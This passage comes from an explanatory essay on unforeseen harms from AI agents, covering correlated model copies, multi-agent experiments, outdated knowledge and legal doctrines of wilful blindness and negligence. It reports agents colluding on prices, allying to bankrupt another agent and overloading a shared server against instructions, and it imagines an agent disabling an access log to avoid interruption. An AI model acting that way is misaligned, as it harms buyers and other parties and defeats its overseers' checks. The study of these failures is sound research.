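| Perfect copies | 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

Someone who tests the advisers one at a time will see no difference between the groups, because each adviser is equally accurate in all of them. The difference matters to a hospital that buys a second opinion from another company whose product runs the same model. A perfect reporter for either product can honestly put the chance of a mistake at one in ten. But the two instances may not know that they are copies of the same model, and then neither can warn the hospital that their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

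Real instances are not perfect copies in this sense, since models choose their words partly at random and receive different prompts, but they can still be very alike. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, built a chain of five AI agents that had to choose a treatment for a patient. The second agent recommended the plan that clinical guidelines supported, and the third played a senior doctor with a biased preference for a worse one. In ten runs, the last two agents, an auditor and a summariser, kept to the guidelines. In ten more, their prompts described the doctor as highly experienced but also warned that authorities can be wrong, and these two agents chose the worse plan every time. Ten hospitals using this second set-up would not have discovered the error by comparing answers.

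The set-up can affect behavior as much as the model does. When a user requested help with a trip to "Springfield", GPT-4o working alone asked which of several American cities the user meant. As the first agent in a chain, it picked one without asking. Huang and colleagues ran four tests of this kind three times each, and the first agent never asked for clarification. The copies behaved less uniformly in other tests. In six of ten runs, a system that checked news stories ended up accepting a false story.

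Discussion can make advisers less independent too. In another of the experiments, seven agents who had read customer reviews argued with three engineers who had found the real fault in a smartphone. A moderator that began on the engineers' side switched to the majority's wrong remedy in all four runs. When the engineers were in the majority, a moderator that began on the other side usually switched to theirs. The moderator tended to side with the majority whether or not it was right, which is a poor rule if a developer can add copies to one side at almost no cost.

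### Four copies and a shared reserve

Copies of a model can make the same error without interacting. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) instead simulated four copies whose choices affected what the others could do later. Each copy managed one user's electricity supply. A user has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare by day and needs 10 kWh at night, including 3 kWh for uses it can switch off. If it saves its whole surplus in its own battery, it is still 2.75 kWh short each night. It can request this amount from a reserve shared by all four users, or buy expensive power from the grid.

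The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts with 30. Each day it regains

r × S × (1 − S/K),

where S is the energy in the reserve, K its capacity and r its rate of regeneration. The gain is zero when the reserve is empty or full and greatest when it is half full, at rK/4. Heavy use also wears the reserve out and lowers its capacity.

The four users together are 11 kWh short each night. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied r so that the most the reserve could regain was above, equal to or below this figure. Each copy had instructions to keep its own supply going. The copies could not communicate or see one another's requests, and they did not know that a run would last 24 rounds. The table gives the average reserve gap over ten runs. The gap measures how far the reserve fell below half its capacity, from 0 if it never did to 1 if it was always empty:

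| Most the reserve can regain per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.00 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10.00 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

In the last condition, the copies nearly emptied the reserve in 29 of the 30 runs, on average between rounds 14 and 20. They paid for this themselves by having to buy power from the grid, more than 93 per cent of it in the second half of the run.

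In the first twelve rounds, the GPT copies together requested only 4 per cent more per round than the most the reserve could regain. If each user had cut their use by only about half a kilowatt-hour a night, the reserve could have stayed close to half full.

Selfishness alone doesn't explain the result. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what purely self-interested users would do if each followed one fixed rule. Those who valued each round at 95 per cent of the one before preserved the reserve in every condition shown in the table. At 90 per cent, they drained it about as badly as the Grok copies did. The models therefore behaved like impatient users, but the calculation doesn't show how they reached their decisions.

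All three models failed in the same conditions, although they come from different companies, so switching suppliers would not have saved the reserve. The experiment never mixed models in one group, so it doesn't show whether different models would have balanced one another. More reasoning helped only Gemini, cutting its gap in the worst condition from 0.455 to 0.102.

### Did no copy see the harm coming?

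People often call such results emergent. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that cannot be deduced or explained from that of its single components. By that standard the word seems too strong for the drained reserve, because the harm could at least have been deduced from a single copy's prompt. Each copy could read in its prompt that the four users had the same role, that heavy drawing would lower future capacity for everyone, and what the expected gain for the day was. A copy that planned to request 2.75 kWh could have multiplied by four and seen that the total, 11, was more than 9.17.

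Nobody knows whether any copy did the calculation. Each copy gave a short reason for every choice, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do not report those reasons. They add that poor planning, an incomplete understanding of how the reserve refills and a failure to coordinate could all produce the same pattern.

Huang and colleagues published some of what their agents wrote, and one agent foresaw the harm. Three agents, A, B and C, each needed the same processor for two jobs, the first taking six hours and the second four. The first 20 hours of processor time cost $30 each, and later hours cost $150. Each agent started with $180, just enough for its first job at the lower rate. An agent that had finished a job could move another agent to the front of the queue, and in four of six trials A did this for C, who was behind B. In one log, C then decided to do the same for A and noted that "Agent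 B will now be bankrupted". If A and C take turns, their four jobs fill the 20 cheaper hours exactly, leaving none for B. A perfect reporter for C would have named B if asked whether C's choice would harm anyone.

In another experiment, the agents had been told about the danger in advance. Five agents shared a server that could supply 20 units of computing power, and each could request between 2 and 8. If the total exceeded 20, each agent received

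its request × (20 / total requested)².

If all five agents ask for 4, they get 4 each. If one asks for 8 instead, it gets about 5.6 and the others get about 2.8. If all five ask for 8, they get only 2 each, but an agent that asks for 4 while the others ask for 8 gets about 1.2. So an agent gets the most by asking for the maximum, whatever the others do. The agents were instructed to avoid exceeding the limit, and they saw reports on the allocations after every round. They still overloaded the server, even when the instructions made avoiding this the top priority. A perfect reporter could have warned people, since the agents knew about the problem even though this knowledge did not stop them.

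The evidence about prices is more ambiguous. Three sellers offered identical goods that cost them 10 to supply, and the seller with the lowest price won each round. They could exchange messages, but no prompt mentioned fixing prices. Huang and colleagues counted a run as collusion if prices climbed over ten rounds or stayed high. By that measure, the sellers colluded in one of five runs with a basic prompt, in none of five when the prompt advised them to value long-term returns, and in three of five when it also gave them a patient character. In one run, all three charged 15 from the start and wrote about working together to avoid price wars.

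Those sellers clearly knew the price was high, but their published messages don't mention what it cost buyers. If a model doesn't count a high price as harm, its reporter may answer "No" to "Will this harm anyone?" A narrower question would help, such as how much less buyers would pay if the sellers competed.

These experiments were small, and the models that Huang and colleagues name are old ones, such as GPT-4o. What an agent writes is also only a rough guide to what it has worked out. But the logs are enough to reject the general claim that no participant represents a harm caused by interaction, because some participants do. Others have the facts but need to be asked a better question.

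### "What if every copy does this?"

The obvious question to put to an instance is what would happen if every copy did the same. Answering it makes the instance treat its choice as a policy, and anyone can ask it without knowing about the particular harm. In the energy experiment, the question leads the instance to multiply by four, which exposes the danger. For small risks that add up, it leads the instance to convert a one-in-a-million chance into an expected number of people affected.

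For copies with similar prompts, the question also gives a fairly good forecast of what they will do. When the reserve could regain at most 10 kWh, the gap averaged 0.355 across the ten runs with Grok, with a standard deviation of only 0.001. An instance can often start from what it is about to do itself when predicting what its copies will do.

But the answer may not settle what to do. Suppose a health service's chatbot tells people which walk-in clinic to use. An instance sends a patient to a clinic that is usually quiet, which is good advice for one patient. If the manager asks what would happen if every copy recommended this clinic, a perfect reporter says that it might become overcrowded. Whether it will depends on three figures:

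extra patients per day = N × f × g,

where N is the number of people who ask, f the share of them to whom the chatbot recommends this clinic, and g the share of those who go. Say the clinic can take 100 more patients a day. If 10,000 people ask, the chatbot names the clinic to 60 per cent of them, and 5 per cent of those go, 300 extra patients arrive. If only 1,000 people ask, 30 arrive and the advice works well. The instance has the same conversation in both cases, so its reporter gives the same answer.

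An instance normally cannot find N, because nothing in a conversation indicates how many others there are. It can estimate f from its own behaviour, but less reliably if other services use the model with different instructions or if other models give similar advice. The last figure, g, depends on how people respond. Some will ignore the advice, and others will see the queue and leave. Regular patients may go elsewhere and fill a second clinic that the chatbot never mentioned. The agent in the archive example could open an access log, but here the relevant log may belong to the developer, and the clinics may hold the rest of the information.

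If the instances had the figures, they could avoid the harm without communicating. If 500 people a day would follow a recommendation to use this clinic, each instance could recommend it with a probability of one in five, and about 100 people would go. Without the figures, an instance has no good reason to choose one in five over one in two.

### Who could hold the missing figures?

The developer is best placed to know how many instances are running and what they recommend, but what it should look for depends on the harm. In the case of the overcrowded clinic, every conversation is harmless when read alone, so a monitor that checks conversations one by one will find nothing. The developer has to count clinic recommendations by place and time, and someone has to think of doing this before the queues form.

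If a thousand conversations in a billion involve dangerous doses, those individual conversations are bad, but they are hard to find. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would probably contain none of them. An automatic monitor could read every conversation, but even if it caught every real case and wrongly flagged only one harmless conversation in a thousand, it would produce about a million false alarms. Only about one flagged conversation in a thousand would be a real case.

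Usage data also covers only the conversation itself, so a developer can see that its model told a user what dose to take, but not whether the user took it or ended up in hospital. The developer can't count conversations with a competitor's model, or with copies of its own model that customers run on their own computers. Slow effects are even harder to trace. Darius and colleagues give the example of social media, where ranking algorithms and people's opinions influence each other and polarisation grows over time. This can't be seen in any single recommendation, and even a large change in the totals might have another cause.

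Regulators and public bodies often have data on results that developers lack. A health service records waiting times and poisonings, and a competition authority can compare prices across a whole market. These bodies see the results of every company's models together, but they can't tell which results came from a model's advice unless developers share their counts. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutional AI* that agents which behave well alone can drift into collusion that audits of single agents miss. They propose enforceable rules for the whole system, which would set who may act, what overseers can observe, what consequences each action carries, and how people record and review evidence. The proposal is theoretical, and like any other it would need the developers' figures.

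The developer or the health service could also give the figures to the model. If the chatbot's prompt included the number of people it had already sent to each clinic that day, an instance could work out that the quiet clinic was filling up, which it could not otherwise discover. Its reporter could then reveal this.

Shared figures can also cause problems. If every instance reads the same hourly count, they may all switch their recommendations from the first clinic to the next at once and fill it. Darius and colleagues include this kind of herding among the risks in an imagined electricity market, where trading agents that move together make prices unstable. More frequent counts and some randomness in the recommendations would help.

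Figures also help little when each agent gains by ignoring them. The five agents on the shared server received a report after every round but still asked for too much. Changing the prompts reduced the overload without ending it, so Huang and colleagues conclude that such systems may need hard limits or better coordination. In the processor queue, an $80 fee for moving another agent forward made the alliance between A and C temporary. Fewer runs then ended with some agents taking all the cheap hours while another could not finish, although C now completed only its first job. Staged release, which gives a model to a few users first, can miss a harm that appears only at full scale, such as the crowding at the clinic. But if the clinic takes bookings and closes the list after 100 extra patients, it will not be overwhelmed, even if no instance knows how many others are recommending it.

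## How does outdated knowledge lead to harms a model does not foresee?

The clinic chatbot lacked figures that somebody else had. A model can also go wrong because a fact it learned correctly has since changed. Developers train a language model on text collected up to a date called the knowledge cutoff, and the weights normally stay fixed after release. Developers usually release the model months after the cutoff, and people may use it for another year or more.

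Suppose the clinic's imaging software used to keep old scans on the clinic's own computers, and the hospital group's agent learned this from a manual in its training data. After the training cutoff, a new version of the software moved the scans to the archive that the agent now plans to delete. Even if the manager asks specifically whether the clinic's imaging software keeps its scans in that archive, the reporter honestly answers "No", because that was true when the manual was written.

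### How old is a model's knowledge?

A developer's stated cutoff is only a rough guide to what a model knows. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) has 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, about financial facts that became public that month. It measures a model's cutoff as the month in which accuracy reaches the low level seen in later months. OpenAI states a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra and 16 February 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the measured cutoff for both is June.

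A model's knowledge can also become less reliable well before the stated date. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began falling in October 2025 and reached its low level in June 2026, the month Anthropic states. For the older Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives two dates: February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for the end of the training data. Li and colleagues also estimated February, but their estimate moved by several months when they resampled the questions. The dates may differ for subjects other than finance.

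Training data is thinner for recent events, probably because people have had less time to write about them. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, searched an open training corpus for the titles of medical reviews and found that older reviews came up more often than newer ones. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, found that models' accuracy on current guidelines fell steadily as the guidelines became more recent, so medical knowledge may decline gradually rather than drop sharply at the cutoff.

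Asking a model for its cutoff may not give the right date. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 gave its cutoff as April 2024, nine months before the developer's date, and Claude 3 Opus gave 2021 instead of August 2023.

### What year does the model think it is?

A model also needs today's date to work out how old its knowledge is. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) reports two tests of which year models treat as current. One test asked models directly for the year. The other gave them openings such as "In 2022 there" and checked whether the next word was "was" or "is", to find the year at which each model switches from the past tense. In models trained to follow instructions, both methods gave a year within one year of the end of the training data.

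Putting a date in the prompt corrected the year that models stated 94.6 per cent of the time across 351 target years, but it changed the year implied by their verb tenses only 1.7 per cent of the time. Most of the models were small, and verb tense may have little effect on a model's advice. But a model that has no date in its prompt, and treats the year its training data ended as the present, has no reason to allow for later changes.

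### How quickly do facts go out of date?

Suppose a fact changes at a constant rate r per year. Divide t years into n short steps. The chance of a change in one step is about rt/n, so the chance of no change in any of them is about (1 − rt/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−rt) as the steps get shorter. This gives

chance that the fact has changed = 1 − e^(−rt).

For a plan that relies on k independent facts, the chance that at least one has changed is 1 − e^(−krt). At a rate of 10 per cent a year:

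| Age of the knowledge | 1 fact | 5 facts | 20 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 18 months | 14% | 53% | 95% |
| 3 years | 26% | 78% | 99.8% |

An agent can therefore be wrong to trust a plan even when it is right to trust each fact behind it. If the manager asks about 20 facts one at a time, the reporter can honestly answer that each is probably still true. If she asks whether all 20 are still true, it should answer that at least one of them almost certainly is not.

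The rate is hard to know and varies between subjects. Vladika and colleagues found 1,535 medical questions that the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, had reviewed more than once. The verdict had changed on 512 of them, or about a third, which is roughly the share the formula gives after four years at 10 per cent a year. But reviewers often return to a question because new evidence has appeared, so this sample probably overstates how often medical verdicts change.

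Facts are also rarely independent. One software release can change ten of them at once, which makes a plan more likely to be entirely unaffected, but also more likely to fail in many places. The time t should be measured from when the model was last well informed about the fact. If that was nine months before the stated cutoff, 18 months becomes 27, and the chance that a single fact has changed rises from 14 to 20 per cent.

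### Outdated advice in medicine, law and software

Researchers have measured the effects of outdated knowledge in several fields, including medicine. Guan and colleagues wrote 721 questions about points on which a newer clinical guideline differed from an older one. The options were the current advice, the old advice, two wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current advice 71 per cent of the time, the old advice 15 per cent, and "I don't know" only 2.5 per cent. These questions named the year of the guideline, a hint that a patient is unlikely to give.

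A change in the law can reverse the correct answer overnight. Until the end of 2024, a German tenant's objection to an eviction notice was invalid without a handwritten signature, but since then an email has been enough. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested two models on 115 questions about amendments made after their training data ended. Working from memory, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome 40 per cent of the time, and its legal reasoning was never fully correct. Guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right. The prompt supplied a sentence to use if the information was insufficient. ChatGPT-5.1 never used it, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 used it 22 times.

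Outdated knowledge seems to explain only some of the security flaws in the software libraries that models choose. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks from Stack Overflow and told them to note a version number beside each library they used. In 46 per cent of GPT-5.4's tasks, at least one version had a known security flaw. The tasks used only libraries with some recorded flaw, so that figure needs a baseline. When GPT-5.4 instead wrote a separate list of libraries, it left nearly all the versions unspecified, and the researchers filled in the newest release. Even then, 28 per cent of the tasks had a known flaw, so the choice of old versions seems to account for less than half of the 46 per cent.

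The models also chose versions that no longer worked. Depending on the model, between 8 and 134 tasks failed because a library needed a module that Python had removed in 2023. A programmer can at least see that an installation has failed, whereas a version with a security flaw installs normally.

Depending on the model, 72 to 91 per cent of the flaws were public before its cutoff, so some models may have read about a flaw and recommended the version anyway. The median version was 9 to 31 months older than the cutoff, probably because popular old versions appear so often in training text. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) studied open models that could produce a newer fact but gave the old one by default. Putting a date at the start of the prompt recovered the newer fact in 61 to 81 per cent of these cases. A manager with a perfect reporter could do something similar by asking whether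 the chosen version has known flaws, but this would not reveal flaws discovered after the cutoff.

### Not knowing, not suspecting and not checking

When a fact really has changed since the cutoff, the agent may be in one of three positions. It may allow for a change but have no source that records one. It may not suspect that the fact could have changed, which is a form of unawareness. Or it may suspect a change and fail to look, although the new manual is available. In the imaging example, the manager would hear:

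| The agent's position | "Does the software keep its scans here?" | A useful follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Allows for a change but has no newer source | "Probably not, but my information is 18 months old." | "Who would know?" "The clinic or the software company." |
| Does not suspect a change | "No." | "Could a newer version store them elsewhere?" "Yes." |
| Suspects a change but has not checked | "Probably not." | "Have you read the current manual?" "No." |

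The flat "No" is the most dangerous answer because it gives the manager no reason to ask anything more. She can still ask how old the agent's information is without knowing what has changed. Giving the agent today's date also helps, since it can then estimate t.

In the legal experiment, ChatGPT-5.1 answered without a warning, but it may still have represented some doubt, which a reporter could reveal. The experiment does not show whether it did.

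Recent models check for current information more often than earlier ones did. According to figures cited in *AX is the New AEO* (2026), frontier models search the web on about nine in ten questions that depend on recent information. Among business users, the share of ChatGPT's searches tied to the current year rose from 6 to 87 per cent between January and May 2026. But a model may not check when a question doesn't seem to need current information, such as where a program keeps its files.

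### Does looking it up solve the problem?

Search helps most when it finds the correct version of the relevant document. In the German experiment, web search raised ChatGPT-5.1's share of correct outcomes only from 40 to 47 per cent, but raised Claude Sonnet 3.7's from 24 to 63 per cent. Prior and colleagues built a system that took the date of the case from the question and retrieved only the laws in force on that date. With it, both models got at least 83 per cent right.

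The newest document can be the wrong one to use. On questions where an older version of the law applied, ChatGPT-5.2 got 50 per cent right from memory, 47 per cent with web search and 73 per cent when given the dated laws. In medicine, Guan and colleagues found that the effect of search tools on accuracy ranged from a loss of about 3 per cent to a gain of about 14 per cent.

Even with the right document, a model may apply only part of a change. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) put both an old recommendation and evidence from its replacement in the prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised 98 per cent of 1,709 changes but fully applied only 78 per cent. For example, it might leave out a condition on who should receive a treatment. Many of these omissions were harmless, since 92 per cent of its recommendations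 were clinically correct. Two doctors reviewed 300 answers from Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, and judged 144 incomplete and 61 of those clinically wrong. Telling Qwen3-4B to prioritise the new evidence left less of the old advice in its answers but did not significantly increase the share of changes it fully applied.

A model may also rely on its memory over a newer document. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes experiments in which supplied text was least likely to change models' answers about facts that change over time or that people dispute. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models relied more on memory when the supplied text was less plausible, although this was in tasks that called for the model's own knowledge. These findings suggest that retrieval may work worst on facts that have changed, where it is most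 needed, because a real change looks implausible given the old fact the model learned thoroughly.

Suppose the agent reads the new manual, notices that it contradicts what the agent had learned, and concludes that the manual is wrong. The reporter will still say that the software does not keep its scans in the archive, because the agent still thinks this is most likely true. The manager would do better to ask whether the agent has read anything that contradicts this, because the reporter will answer yes and she can then call the clinic.

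The most dependable remedies rely less on the model's judgement. Wang and colleagues found that telling models to choose safe library versions made no meaningful difference, but supplying externally set version limits substantially reduced the number of known flaws. Someone has to keep those limits up to date.

### When the world changes during a task

An agent's knowledge can also become outdated after it has looked something up. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, simulated users who returned to an old conversation. In one case, the user had booked a health check for 6 May, which required fasting beforehand according to the notes. On 5 June the user asked how to plan the evening. The agent could check a clock, but it had no record of whether the user had gone to the appointment.

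Of 92 answers in which the agent had checked the clock, 42 still treated the past appointment as upcoming. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made this mistake in 20 of 24 answers, while the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made it in none of 21. In a larger set of 346 answers, 120 treated the appointment as upcoming, and in 116 of those the agent's written reasoning had already noted that the day was past. A perfect reporter would therefore have exposed nearly all of these mistakes if someone had asked whether the appointment was over. The mistake disappeared when the prompt stated that the date had passed.

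Agents have more trouble with changes that nobody tells them about. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents explored environments whose rules changed partway through. In 36 per cent of the relevant episodes, the agent described the environment identically before and after the change. For GPT-6 Luna, the figure was 66 per cent. If these descriptions matched what the agents believed, a truthful reporter would have repeated them. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) points out that long tasks make this worse, because an agent that misses one change bases its later steps on a situation that no longer exists.

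Even an agent that would notice a change needs time to think between looking and acting. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) calls an action stale if it was valid when the agent chose it but the screen changed before the agent acted. Suppose the group's agent checks the archive's access log at 9:00 and finds no users. The clinic connects at 9:40, and the agent deletes the archive at 10:00. If the manager asks at 9:50 whether anyone uses the archive, the reporter honestly answers no, because the agent hasn't seen the clinic connect.

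The decay formula also applies here, with a much shorter t. If an unused archive gains a new user about once a month, the chance that one has appeared since the agent's last check is about 28 per cent after ten days and about 0.14 per cent after one hour. So the manager should ask when the agent last checked. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), which studies agents that use web browsers, recommends checking for relevant changes immediately before acting. This shortens the gap between checking and acting but doesn't eliminate it, because an agent using a browser can't do both in a single step. A storage system could eliminate it by refusing to delete an archive that anyone has opened since the agent's last check.

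## When should an AI agent have known?

The hospital group's agent could have read the access log before deleting the archive. Courts and philosophers have long judged people who cause harm because they did not find something out, often by asking whether they should have known. We can ask the same question about an AI agent.

### From knowledge to strict liability

The law grades fault partly by what a person had in mind. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, arranges the grades in a hierarchy with purpose at the top, and warns that the terms vary between legal systems. Below purpose come the grades that depend on knowledge. The table applies them to someone who deletes the archive, and adds what a perfect reporter would answer if that someone were an AI agent:

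| Grade | State of mind | Answer to "Does anyone need this archive?" |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Knows that the clinic needs it | "Yes, the clinic." |
| Wilful blindness | Thinks the clinic very probably needs it, and avoids finding out | "Very probably." |
| Recklessness | Sees a substantial risk and deletes it anyway | "There is a real chance." |
| Negligence | Sees no such risk, though a careful person would have | "No." |
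| Strict liability | Irrelevant, because the harm is enough | Could be any of these |

Lawyers also speak of constructive knowledge, which the law ascribes to someone who ought to have had it, whatever that person really believed.

The top three grades require a belief, either in the fact or in a risk, so an honest reporter would reveal them to anyone who asked. Negligence doesn't, so a negligent agent with a perfect reporter sincerely answers "No" when asked whether it had such a belief. People can discover its fault only by comparing what it knew with what it could have found out.

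Juries have no such reporter. Ashton quotes an English trial judge who told jurors that they could not take the top off a man's head and look at his intent. An algorithm's forecasts may be open to inspection, which should make the upper grades easier to prove. But Ashton adds that some algorithms learn which actions are rewarded without forecasting what those actions will cause.

### Choosing not to look

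The U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011) distinguished wilful blindness from recklessness and negligence. SEB had patented a deep fryer in the United States. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought an SEB fryer made for a foreign market, so it had no US patent markings, and copied everything but its appearance. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether it could sell its version, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's. He missed the patent, and Pentalpha supplied the fryers to an American company.

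Pentalpha was liable only if it knew that the American sales would infringe a patent. The Court held that wilful blindness counts as knowledge and has two requirements:

1. The defendant believes there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The defendant takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

A lower court had required only "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk". The Supreme Court rejected this standard because a known risk may be too small, and a person can be indifferent without making any effort to stay ignorant. It still ruled against Pentalpha, by eight votes to one, because a jury could easily have found that the company had blinded itself.

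The Court had used this idea as early as 1899, when it said that a bank officer acts wilfully if he purposely avoids learning whether a customer has the money to cover a cheque. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement*, *Global-Tech* was the first case in which the Court applied the doctrine to a civil patent dispute. Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge. The majority cited the traditional rationale that people who deliberately avoid learning the truth are as culpable as people who know it.

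Suppose the hospital group's agent thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the clinic needs the archive, and turns off the access log so that no entry can interrupt the deletion. The agent then meets both requirements. If it merely leaves the log unread, it is doubtful that it meets the second. If it thinks the chance is 5 per cent, it fails the first, however carefully it avoids the log.

A manager with a perfect reporter could test the first requirement by asking how probable the agent thought the harm was. The second is harder to test because it concerns why the agent did not look, and the agent may have no record of its reasons. The test also misses an agent that never suspects harm, and training might produce such an agent.

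### How much checking does care require?

Nobody can check everything, so negligence law needs a test for which checks a person owes to others. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944, a tug's crew was moving barges in New York Harbor when a group of the barges broke loose. A tanker's propeller made a hole in one, the *Anna C*. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak because her attendant had left the afternoon before. She sank with her cargo of flour.

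Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on three things: the probability P that the barge will break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable for leaving out a precaution if

B < P × L.

Keeping an attendant on board was a modest burden, and the danger was considerable in a crowded wartime harbour where tugs were constantly moving barges, so the barge's owner had to bear part of the loss. Hand required an attendant only during daylight working hours and allowed absence with a good excuse.

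The formula can be applied to the archive with some invented figures. Suppose that deleting an archive somebody needs does $200,000 of harm. A careful administrator considers three checks in order, and each is certain to reveal the danger it looks for:

| Check | Burden B | Probability P of the danger | P × L | Is the check owed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the access log | $5 | 2% | $4,000 | Yes |
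| If the log shows no users, ask every clinic | $1,500 | 0.2% | $400 | No |
| If no clinic objects, test every machine without the archive | $50,000 | 0.1% | $200 | No |

On these figures, the agent should have known about a clinic that appears in the log. It was not negligent in missing a scanner that only needs the folder to exist, unless a less burdensome test was available. So under the formula, an agent is not negligent for some of the harms that an honest reporter cannot reveal.

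The figures matter more than the formula, and they are hard to get. Hand offered the algebra to bring the idea "into relief", and there is no agreed dollar value for a patient's health. In negligence law, P is the probability that a reasonable person would have seen. An agent that honestly puts the danger at one in a million would calculate P × L as 20 cents and consider reading the log wasteful, but its sincerity is no excuse. L also includes losses to strangers, so an agent that cares only about storage costs may undervalue the check.

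There is also no liability for skipping a check that would have made no difference. Hand considered the collision damage and the sinking damage separately. An attendant could not have prevented the collision, because the men who inspected the ropes would have ignored him, so the barge's owner recovered that loss in full. But an attendant could have called the tugs before the barge sank, so the owner had to bear a third of that loss. Likewise, not checking the log would not make anyone liable for the scanner if the log would have shown nothing about it.

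### Does common practice excuse ignorance?

A company might reply that nobody else's agents read access logs either. Hand (1932) dealt with a similar defence in *The T.J. Hooper*. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York each lost a barge in a gale. The weather bureau had broadcast warnings twice a day. Four other tows took shelter in time, and at least three of their masters had received the morning forecast or something like it. The two tugs missed the forecasts because their radio sets, which belonged to the masters personally, were not working.

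Only one shipping line supplied its tugs with radios. Hand accepted that common practice is usually prudent but denied that it sets the standard, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He held that courts decide what care requires, and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". A suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and the tugs had no other way to learn of some dangers.

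The case is weaker authority than those sentences suggest. Hand also found no general custom about radios, since some tugs had them and others did not, so he didn't need to overrule a universal practice. But his reasoning suggests that the habits of AI companies would be evidence of what is reasonable, without settling the matter. A company that lets its agents delete archives without reading them would be in a weak position if a few competitors already required a check.

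### Does blame reach the later act?

The two masters saw fair weather on the evening they passed the last shelter and kept going, which was sensible given what they knew. The fault was earlier, when nobody made sure that the radios worked.

The philosopher Holly Smith examined this structure in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). A doctor fails to read a journal and later harms a patient with a treatment the journal had warned against. Smith calls the earlier failure a benighting act, because it leaves him unaware of the danger. When he treats the patient, he believes he is helping. Is he to blame for the treatment, or only for not reading the journal?

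On one view, the doctor is to blame only for not reading the journal. A second doctor who also didn't read it, but never met such a patient, was just as careless, and the two differ only in luck. The first doctor meant well when he chose the treatment and had no reason to doubt it. On the opposing view, his own carelessness doesn't excuse him. Doctors read journals to avoid this kind of harm, so he is also to blame for the harm his neglect caused, much as a drunk driver is to blame for a crash he was too drunk to avoid.

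The second view fits ordinary judgments better, but its explanation of blame has to stop somewhere. If the doctor skipped the journal because he did not realise that it mattered, his blame depends on whether he should have realised this, which may depend in turn on an earlier lapse. If the chain never reaches a moment when he knowingly did wrong, defenders of this view must either excuse him or accept that people can be blameworthy for a lapse they never noticed.

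When an AI agent causes harm unknowingly, the earlier failure is often that of a person. The agent may have an outdated picture of the clinic's software because nobody gave it the current manual, or may overlook the clinic because nobody gave it access to the log. Deletion may then be the best choice available to the agent, although the people who set up the agent should have known better. Even if nobody is to blame for the deletion itself, those people can be blamed for deploying the agent without access to the log.

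### Whose knowledge counts?

"The agent should have known" can therefore mean two things. As a design standard, it means the agent should read the log before deleting anything, and engineers can build and test this without deciding whether software can be at fault. As a statement about liability, it has to mean that a person or company is liable, because the agent cannot pay compensation. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, point out that current law treats AI as property. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed statutes that expressly deny it personhood.

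Singapore's Court of Appeal has already had to decide whose knowledge counts when a program makes a trade. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), which Ashton describes, a fault cut a cryptocurrency exchange off from its price data. B2C2's trading program then sold at about 250 times the going rate, using a fallback price that its programmer had set nine months earlier. Quoine, which ran the exchange, cancelled the trades and argued that they were void because B2C2 knew, or should have known, that the other side was trading by mistake. The court considered what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. The argument failed because nobody could show he knew that only a mistaken trader would accept the price.

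The court chose the programmer because the program was deterministic, meaning the same input always gave the same output. That reasoning doesn't easily extend to an agent that learned its behaviour from data, because no programmer decided what it should do with old scans.

Companies raise a related problem because their knowledge is spread across many employees. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) describes two legal approaches. Under the identification doctrine, a company knows what its directing mind (usually its senior managers) knows. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, courts can combine what different employees know.

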